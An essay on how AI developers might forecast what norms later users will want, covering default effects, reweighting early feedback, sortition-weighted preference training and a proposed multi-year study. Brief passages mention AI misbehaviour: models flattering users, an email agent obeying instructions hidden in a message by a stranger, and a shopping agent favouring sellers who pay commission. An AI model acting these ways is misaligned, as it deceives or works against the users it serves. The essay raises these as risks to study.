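With chatbots, the first few sessions seem to matter a good deal. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) examined 139,535 conversations by 7,955 WildChat users between April 2023 and May 2024. In the opening message of each conversation, they separated what the person wanted from how the person asked for it. In "please write a poem about my dog", the poem is the task and "please" is part of the wording.

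People kept bringing new tasks but soon stopped trying new wordings. Among regular users, the average number of different types after i conversations was roughly

tasks = 0.645i + 0.90

wordings = 1.004 × ln(i + 0.768) + 0.45

After 20 conversations, a user had tried about 14 types of task but only three or four types of wording. Users did most of their experimenting with wording in the first three to five sessions.

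People also tended to keep using the words they started with. Those who wrote "please" in any of their first five conversations used it in 29 percent of later ones, compared with 2.5 percent for everyone else. Across 13 such words and phrases, people who used one early later used it about 6 to 49 times as often as those who hadn't.

An obvious explanation is that polite people say "please" both early and late. Zhu and colleagues tried to account for this with a statistical model that gives each person their own baseline tendency to use a word, and early use was still strongly linked to later use. But saying "please" in the first five sessions is itself a sign of politeness, so the model can't fully separate a habit formed with the chatbot from one the person already had. The researchers acknowledge that their data can't establish causes.

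Each person's messages to the chatbot grew more similar to their own earlier ones, but the differences between people remained. This is evidence against the chatbot having taught everyone to write the same way. The result agrees with the stable habits on Bing Copilot, and it suggests that people can settle quickly into different habits. If so, an early user's habits would poorly predict a newcomer's, even if both hardly change after the first week.

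A new model can disrupt these habits. When 246 people who had used GPT-3.5 moved to GPT-4, their wording varied about as much as a typical beginner's. They had chosen to switch, so they may have been unusually willing to experiment. Still, developers may learn more clearly whether people like a different default just after a major update than after users have settled into a routine.

How someone phrases a request is not a norm of model behaviour, but Zhu and colleagues cite a finding by other researchers that is more directly related to norms. In what is called criteria drift, people's standards for judging a model's answers shift as they see more of them. Someone may at first expect a source for every claim, but stop seeing a missing source as a fault after reading fifty fluent answers without any. If a developer then asks that person to rate answers, the model has already influenced the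 standard they apply.

Randomised experiments give firmer evidence that exposure changes people's views, but it doesn't always make them favour what they were given. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, for example, people given personalised chatbots ended up less accepting of seeking advice from AI than people given an ordinary one. Developers therefore shouldn't assume that newcomers will get used to whatever early users chose.

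### Settings that people leave alone

Many people do not change a chatbot's defaults. In a December 2025 UK survey, Enock and Margetts asked people who used chatbots at least weekly whether they typically adjusted the tone, for example to make it more formal, friendly or cynical. Of these users, 74.8 percent said they did not.

Some of them must like the standard tone. Others may not know about the setting, not care enough to look for it, or just type "be blunt" when they want bluntness. Being new to chatbots is a less likely reason, since more than half of the regular users had used them for over a year. The sample came from an online panel in which 89 percent rated their digital skills as good or very good, so the general public may change settings even less. Tone is also a minor matter, and people might take more trouble over a setting that controls their money.

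The answers nevertheless show why a developer shouldn't count everyone who keeps a default as a supporter. Suppose a developer randomly gives half of its new users an agent that asks before small purchases and the other half an agent that doesn't, and lets everyone switch. Let n be the share of people who never change the setting, and w the share of the rest who want an agent that doesn't ask. The shares who end up with such an agent are

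started without asking: a = n + (1 − n)·w

started with asking: b = (1 − n)·w

Suppose 75 percent of users keep whichever agent they start with without making a choice (n), and 30 percent of the rest want the agent that doesn't ask (w). Then 82.5 percent of those who start with that agent keep it (a), and 7.5 percent of those who start with the other agent switch to it (b). A developer that had started everyone with the agent that doesn't ask would see 82.5 percent keep it and might think the rule was very popular. With both groups, the developer can calculate n = a − b and w = b / (1 − n), and find that only 30 percent of those who make a choice want it.

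That calculation doesn't show what the other 75 percent want. To find out, the developer could require a third random group to choose when they set up the agent, with no option already selected. These users would be choosing only for their own agents, so the developer would also have to ask them what the rule should be for everyone.

### Telling foresight from influence

The same experiment can test a forecast about norms if the developer follows people for long enough. Suppose 60 percent of early users support letting an AI make small purchases without asking, compared with 30 percent of newcomers on their first day. The table gives invented results for the newcomers a year later.

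| Explanation | Support if the agent asked (%) | Support if it didn't ask (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foresight | 60 | 60 |
| Influence | 30 | 60 |
| Some of each | 45 | 60 |
| Reaction against the default | 40 | 20 |

If the developer had given everyone the agent that doesn't ask, the first three rows would look identical. In each, support would rise from 30 to 60 percent and match the early users' opinion exactly.

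Assigning defaults to individuals can miss part of the influence, because people also learn from one another. An employee whose agent asks before paying may sit beside a colleague whose agent doesn't, and both may pick up the office's custom. The music experiment avoided this problem by keeping its eight worlds apart. An AI company could do the same by assigning one default to each workplace, but it would need many workplaces, because even a thousand employees who share a custom amount to little more than one observation of how customs form.

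People can have good reasons for supporting a rule even if they support it because it was the default. Someone who would never have let an agent buy a bus ticket may find, after a month without a choice, that it does so reliably and saves trouble. That person may then have good reason to support the rule. Another person may support it only because they have never seen an agent work differently. If both then spend a month with an agent that the developer has set to ask first, the first person will probably want the old rule back, while the second may be just as happy with the new one.

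Approval of a rule is weaker evidence that people want it when the rule is already the default, because they might have approved it without particularly wanting it. Suppose that among people who have never had a default, a rule they want has a 90 percent chance of winning majority approval and a rule they don't want has a 10 percent chance. Majority approval is then nine times as likely if people want the rule as if they don't. If making the rule the default raises those chances to 95 and 60 percent, approval is only about 1.6 times as likely.

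Making a rule the default weakens disapproval as evidence much less than it weakens approval. In the same example, when there is no default, a majority against the rule is nine times as likely if people don't want it as if they do. When the rule is the default, a majority against it is still eight times as likely. A developer can therefore learn more from finding that most newcomers dislike a rule they have lived with for a year than from finding that most are content with it.

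## Correcting early feedback and checking it against later users

A developer that randomises its defaults may wait a year or more for a useful answer, and it has to release an agent before then. In the meantime, it can use the early feedback it already has. If it knows how its current users differ from the people it expects later, it can correct for some of the differences. Each correction rests on an assumption that the developer can't test with that feedback alone.

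### Reweighting the sample

Reweighting addresses the composition effect. The developer divides people into groups, or cells, by traits such as age and occupation, and measures support for a rule in each cell. It then averages the cells in the proportions in which they occur in the population of interest. Statisticians call this post-stratification. If N is the number of people a cell has in the population and y is support in that cell, then

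corrected support = sum of (N × y) / sum of N

In an invented example, 80 percent of the early users sampled have technical jobs. Of those, 75 percent support letting an agent make small purchases without asking, compared with 40 percent of the rest. Overall support is therefore 68 percent (0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 40). If only 10 percent of later users will have technical jobs, correcting for this lowers the estimate from a majority to 43.5 percent (0.1 × 75 + 0.9 × 40).

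The correction makes the estimate less precise. In a sample of 1,000, the 200 people without technical jobs now carry 90 percent of the weight, so the margin of error rises from about 3 points to about 6.

A larger sample would fix that, but reweighting would still assume that non-technical people in the sample think like those outside it. A florist who gave an agent her card details in its first month on sale is probably not a typical florist. If support among the non-technical people missing from the sample is actually 30 percent, true overall support is 34.5 percent (0.1 × 75 + 0.9 × 30). Reweighting would then remove about three quarters of the original error, but nothing in the sample would reveal the remaining nine points.

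Finer cells make the assumption more plausible, because a florist who loves gadgets then represents only other florists who love gadgets. But they also leave very few people in each cell. Multilevel regression deals with this by estimating how much each trait raises or lowers support, and pulling estimates based on little data towards the average. The estimate for a cell with two respondents comes mostly from people in other cells who share some of their traits.

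### Predicting an election from Xbox players

The best-known success of this method is *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015). It used 750,148 interviews with 345,858 Xbox players, collected during the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election. Men made up 93 percent of the sample but 47 percent of the electorate, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65 percent of the sample but 19 percent of the electorate.

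The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost to Barack Obama. The size of the sample did not prevent this error. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* also predicted the wrong winner, despite receiving over two million replies to a postal survey. It forecast a landslide for Alf Landon, who won only two states.

The Xbox researchers divided voters by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote into 176,256 cells, averaging about two respondents each. They took the size of each cell from exit polls of 101,638 voters in 2008, so they could have made the same correction before the 2012 result was known. On the day before the election, their adjusted estimate was 0.6 percentage points from Obama's actual share of the two-party vote. The average error across the states was 2.5 points. Even for women aged 65 and over, who were rare on Xbox, the estimate was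 49.5 percent, compared with 48.5 percent in the exit poll.

AI developers can't expect the same accuracy. A person's party and last vote are excellent predictors of their next vote, and exit polls show how many voters of each kind there are. Nobody knows which traits predict views on AI norms nearly as well, let alone how common those traits will be among later users. Cerina and Duch note in *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling* that recent successes with skewed samples relied on good data, large samples or both. The Xbox sample also included some older women, whereas a company's user base includes no non-users.

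Reweighting estimates what people want now, so forecasting what they will want later takes a further step. Wang and colleagues took that step by comparing polls with results from the 2000, 2004 and 2008 elections, which let them adjust for the tendency of early leads to shrink. An AI developer has no such record of how early opinion about a norm compares with later opinion.

### Reweighting the data that trains a model

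Developers can also apply weights during preference training. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used 57,750 comparisons that 1,394 of the PRISM participants had made between answers. They gave each person the same total weight, regardless of how many comparisons that person had made. They then multiplied this weight by the person's chance of selection in a lottery for a panel that matched US adults on seven traits, such as age, education and religion.

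The test used GPT-5.2 to judge how well different models' answers fitted 75 principles drawn up by a broadly representative group of US adults. The model trained on weighted comparisons beat the one trained on unweighted comparisons 52.0 percent of the time. A third model, trained only on comparisons by 145 people from a single draw of the lottery, beat the unweighted model 61.8 percent of the time.

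Better representation alone can hardly explain the larger figure. Sana and colleagues prove that their weights give the same training target as the average of all the panels the lottery could draw. The single panel's extra advantage must come from something else, such as a lucky draw or training on a small set of comparisons about 20 times instead of twice. When the researchers shortened the training to allow for this repetition, the models ranked in the same order and the gaps between them shrank modestly.

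Reweighting itself therefore seems to have had a small effect. Part of that effect may come from giving each person equal weight, since the unweighted model learned more from people who made more comparisons. The single panel also shows that matching demographic traits is a loose way to represent a population. It matched US adults on all seven traits to within 4.4 points, but only 56 of its 145 members were from PRISM's US sample.

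### Estimating what people would want if they knew more

Weighting can't show what newcomers would want after two years of practice. Political scientists address a similar problem with a method called "enlightened preferences". Econlib (2008) describes a survey that tests people's political knowledge, for example by asking how many senators each state has, and asks which policies they favour. It also records traits such as income, gender, race and party. The analyst estimates how policy views vary with knowledge among people who are otherwise alike, then predicts what each person would say with a perfect score.

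In *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, Althaus (1998) applied the method to US election surveys from 1988 and 1992. He compared the simulated views of a fully informed public with the views people gave, and concluded that low and uneven knowledge often makes surveys misrepresent the mix of opinion in a society.

A developer could replace the politics quiz with ten questions about what AI agents can do and how they fail. Suppose the average score is 4, and 45 percent of the public support giving agents a spending limit instead of having them constantly ask for approval. Among otherwise similar people, each extra correct answer is associated with 3 percentage points more support. A forecaster should use the average score that later users are likely to reach. If that is 6, the forecast is 51 percent. Assuming perfect scores would give 63 percent, but later users won't all get perfect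 scores.

The main objection is that knowledge may stand in for traits that nobody measured. People who know a lot about agents may also be more comfortable with risk, and would have supported the spending limit even without that knowledge. If knowledge accounts for only one of the three points, support will rise to 47 percent instead of 51, and the predicted majority won't appear. Althaus adjusted for many such traits, but according to *Erikson, Althaus, and Why I'm Grateful to be in Econ*, the political scientist Robert Erikson was still unconvinced.

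An experiment can avoid this objection. In 2001, Martin Gilens, another political scientist, reported that giving randomly chosen survey respondents a fact about a policy issue, such as the recent fall in crime, changed their views on what the government should do. Because the respondents were chosen at random, differences in temperament can't explain the result. An AI developer could run a similar experiment by telling randomly chosen users its agent's error rate, though this would show only the immediate effect of one fact.

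Experience also teaches people more than facts. Althaus's book *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* quotes a broader definition from the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, which includes what people would learn if they could try living with each option before choosing. Someone can answer every question about agents correctly without having dealt with an agent's mistake, such as buying the wrong train ticket.

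Estimating what people would want is also different from getting their consent. The October 2026 Model Spec, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, warns models against treating a prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. A developer should be equally careful with a prediction about the public, especially one that favours the rule the developer prefers.

### Supplying the knowledge through discussion

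In deliberative forums, like the one Meta held with Stanford, participants gain the knowledge directly, from briefings and by questioning specialists. Researchers can then compare the same people before and after they learn, whereas estimates of enlightened preferences rely on comparing people who know a lot with different people who know little.

A forum's weakness is that the organisers choose the briefings and the specialists, and a confident speaker may sway a small group. Forums are also expensive, so they can cover only a few rules. If the organisers invite people at random and survey those not invited on the same dates, they can at least rule out the effects of news.

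Simulation and discussion have different weaknesses, so if both moved opinion on a rule in the same direction, that would be fairly good evidence that knowledge matters. But both describe a public that is better informed than the later public may be, and neither provides practical experience. Participants can learn from a briefing that a cautious agent will interrupt its user 40 times a week, but they won't have lived through those interruptions.

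### A study that could count against early users

To find out whether any of these corrections worked, somebody has to record a forecast of the norms later users will want, and later ask those users what they want. A large developer or a group of universities could run the following study.

In February 2027, researchers survey 2,000 early users of agents (people who gave an AI agent access to an account or a payment method before 2027) and 6,000 adults from the general public. They recruit the public sample by post because online panels contain too many people who already use AI. From that sample, they randomly divide 3,000 people who have never given an agent such access into three groups of 1,000.

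| Group of 1,000 | What they receive | What the group helps to measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | An agent that asks before every purchase | Practice with a cautious default |
| B | The same agent, which doesn't ask below $20 | Practice with a looser default |
| C | No agent from the researchers | The effect of news and other outside events |

For safety, the agents can buy only refundable items and spend no more than $50 a month. All three groups answer the same questions again in February 2028 and February 2029. In February 2029, the researchers also survey 3,000 new people from the general public. The forecast is about these new people, who have not taken the survey before.

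Everyone judges 20 rules, five on each of four subjects: spending and sending messages, refusing requests, honesty and disagreement, and protecting people other than the user. For example, one rule covers whether an agent should say on the phone that it is an AI, and another covers whether a model should criticise a business plan when the user asked only for help with spelling. People say what they want for their own agent and, separately, what the default for everyone should be. The second answer is the one to forecast. As in the circuit-board study, one rule should be something few people could want, to catch those who approve of everything.

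Before the first follow-up, the researchers publish their forecasts for 2029 and their definition of an early user. This prevents them from waiting for the results and then choosing a definition that makes early users seem to have predicted well. They also record hours of use and test skill, so that they can score heavy and expert users separately.

The main result would be a single number, k, which the researchers estimate from all 20 rules together:

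later public − public now = k × (early users now − public now)

Suppose 30 percent of the public and 60 percent of early users support a rule in 2027, after reweighting the early users to match the public's age, education and occupation. If public support reaches 39 percent in 2029, the public has closed 9 points of the 30-point gap, so k for that rule is 0.3. A k of 1 means the public ends up where the early users were, and a k of 0 means the early users' views did not help predict change. If k were negative, the early users would be harbingers, because the public would have moved away from their views.

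If the typical gap is about 20 points and unrelated events move each rule by about 6 points, 20 rules are enough to measure k to within about 0.13. The true uncertainty would be somewhat larger because one scandal could affect several rules at once.

The result would count against early users if the whole uncertainty range for k were below 0.25, meaning that the public had closed less than a quarter of the gap in two years. Any threshold is a little arbitrary, so the researchers must fix it in advance. Defenders of early users could still argue that the public needs ten years, but they should have to specify that period in 2027 too.

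A high k would not prove that early users foresaw what later users would want, since developers may have followed the early users' wishes in the meantime. Comparing groups A and B would show how much a default changes support for the purchase rule, and comparing both with group C would show what practice adds. The other 19 rules would each need their own randomised default.

Dropout is the study's greatest practical weakness. Only 37 percent of the Character.AI panel returned after about a year. At that rate, groups A and B would have about 370 people each, and a difference of less than 7 points between them could easily be due to chance. Dropout can also make opinions appear to change when they haven't. In a follow-up on the Xbox poll, Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) adjusted for party and showed that much of the apparent movement during the campaign came from Democrats and Republicans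 responding at different rates.

The researchers could make a similar adjustment by weighting those who return so that their 2027 answers match the original group's. That would not account for people who liked the idea of an agent, had a bad experience with it and then stopped answering. Paying those people well for a final interview would be worthwhile.

### What developers do now

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) is the most detailed published account of a developer using public input. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choice. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content,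 sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 percent is an imperfect measure of support for the Model Spec because OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on data about human preferences. The model's rankings may have matched people's preferences partly because it had learned what people tend to like.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It didn't then ask the participants whether they supported the proposals. The participants all had to read English, and they judged each answer without weighing one principle against another. For example, they could favour allowing erotica without considering children's safety. OpenAI also acknowledges that its methods don't yet capture how principles change over time, which a forecast would need to do.

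OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is investing in more public feedback of this kind. For style, however, the October 2026 revision of the spec retired most of the detailed guidance, and OpenAI now wants models to adapt to each person's preferences, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). That makes it less important to predict whether most people will want warmth or brevity. Adapting to each person doesn't help with rules that have to be the same for everyone, and it could lead models to flatter their users. OpenAI tries to prevent this by keeping objectivity as the default in the spec. A user can ask the model to change that default, but the model should not drop it based on a guess about what the user wants to hear.

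Anthropic's main public exercise supplied the 75 principles in the study of weighted training. Sana and colleagues report that about 1,000 US adults, broadly representative in age, gender, income and geography, proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. They voted on written rules, so the results are closer to norms than OpenAI's rankings of answers. Meta and Stanford also asked participants in their forum about rules, before and after discussion.

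None of these exercises, as published, compares its participants' answers with those of people who took up AI later, though the companies may do so privately. Anthropic's and Meta's samples were not made up only of early users, which reduces the composition effect, but a representative sample of today's public can still be a poor guide to what the public will want in three years. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that outsiders can't even check whether the finished models behave as intended in the instructions to raters. Its list of open questions includes whether preferences collected in a professional setting carry over to users and how repetitive rating changes a rater's own preferences.

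OpenAI has released its participants' answers, so a researcher could run an inexpensive partial check by giving the same prompts to people who start using AI in 2027 and seeing where their answers differ from the 2025 group's. Asking the newcomers again a year later would show whether they had moved towards the earlier answers.

### How much weight expert testers deserve

Reweighting by population reduces the influence of experts, who are a tiny share of the public. That would sometimes be a mistake, because a user who rates an answer can't see what happens when a model gives similar answers to millions of people. When OpenAI reviewed its public input, it also considered whether looser rules could allow mass manipulation and whether a model could reliably tell what a user intended, neither of which participants' answers showed. An expert tester may also notice that an agent with access to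 email will obey instructions a stranger has hidden in a message, while ordinary users would see only that the agent handles email well.

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 seems to support giving testers more say, since some of them had doubts while users were pleased. How much more say they should have depends on how often their doubts are right. Suppose 5 of every 100 updates contain a hidden harm, and testers raise doubts about 4 of these and about 19 of the 95 harmless ones. Then 4 of their 23 warnings are correct, or about one in six. A warning with those odds is worth investigating before release but doesn't justify cancelling the update on its own. A company could find its own figures by recording testers' doubts and later checking which updates caused harm.

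The reply to the case for experts is that detecting a harm is different from deciding a norm. A security specialist may be able to show that asking before every payment stops nine frauds out of ten and interrupts the average user 40 times a week, but has no special authority on whether the protection is worth the interruptions. That depends on how people value their time and money, and someone who would lose their rent money may answer differently from someone who wouldn't notice the loss.

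The reply is mostly right, though harms and norms are not always easy to separate. If a companion chatbot makes people less lonely but they see their friends less often, researchers can measure both changes and still disagree about whether the chatbot has harmed anyone. Explaining a danger may also be dangerous in itself, so if a tester finds that a model gives useful help with making a pathogen, the developer can't publish the details and put the release to a public vote. The public could still decide in advance who may block a release for such reasons, and how soon someone outside the company must review the decision.

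It makes sense to give testers with a good record a lot of weight on whether a harm exists and how likely it is, but no extra weight on what people should put up with to avoid it. A developer that counts each expert as 50 ordinary respondents in a survey gives more influence to the experts' knowledge of security, but also to their unusual optimism about AI and their tolerance for tools that need watching.

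Experts who are right about a harm may still be bad at predicting later users' opinions. Suppose a tester warns that a shopping agent favours sellers who pay the developer a commission. Users will probably come to agree with the tester if journalists expose this a year later, but if users never find out, they may go on approving of the agent and paying slightly too much.
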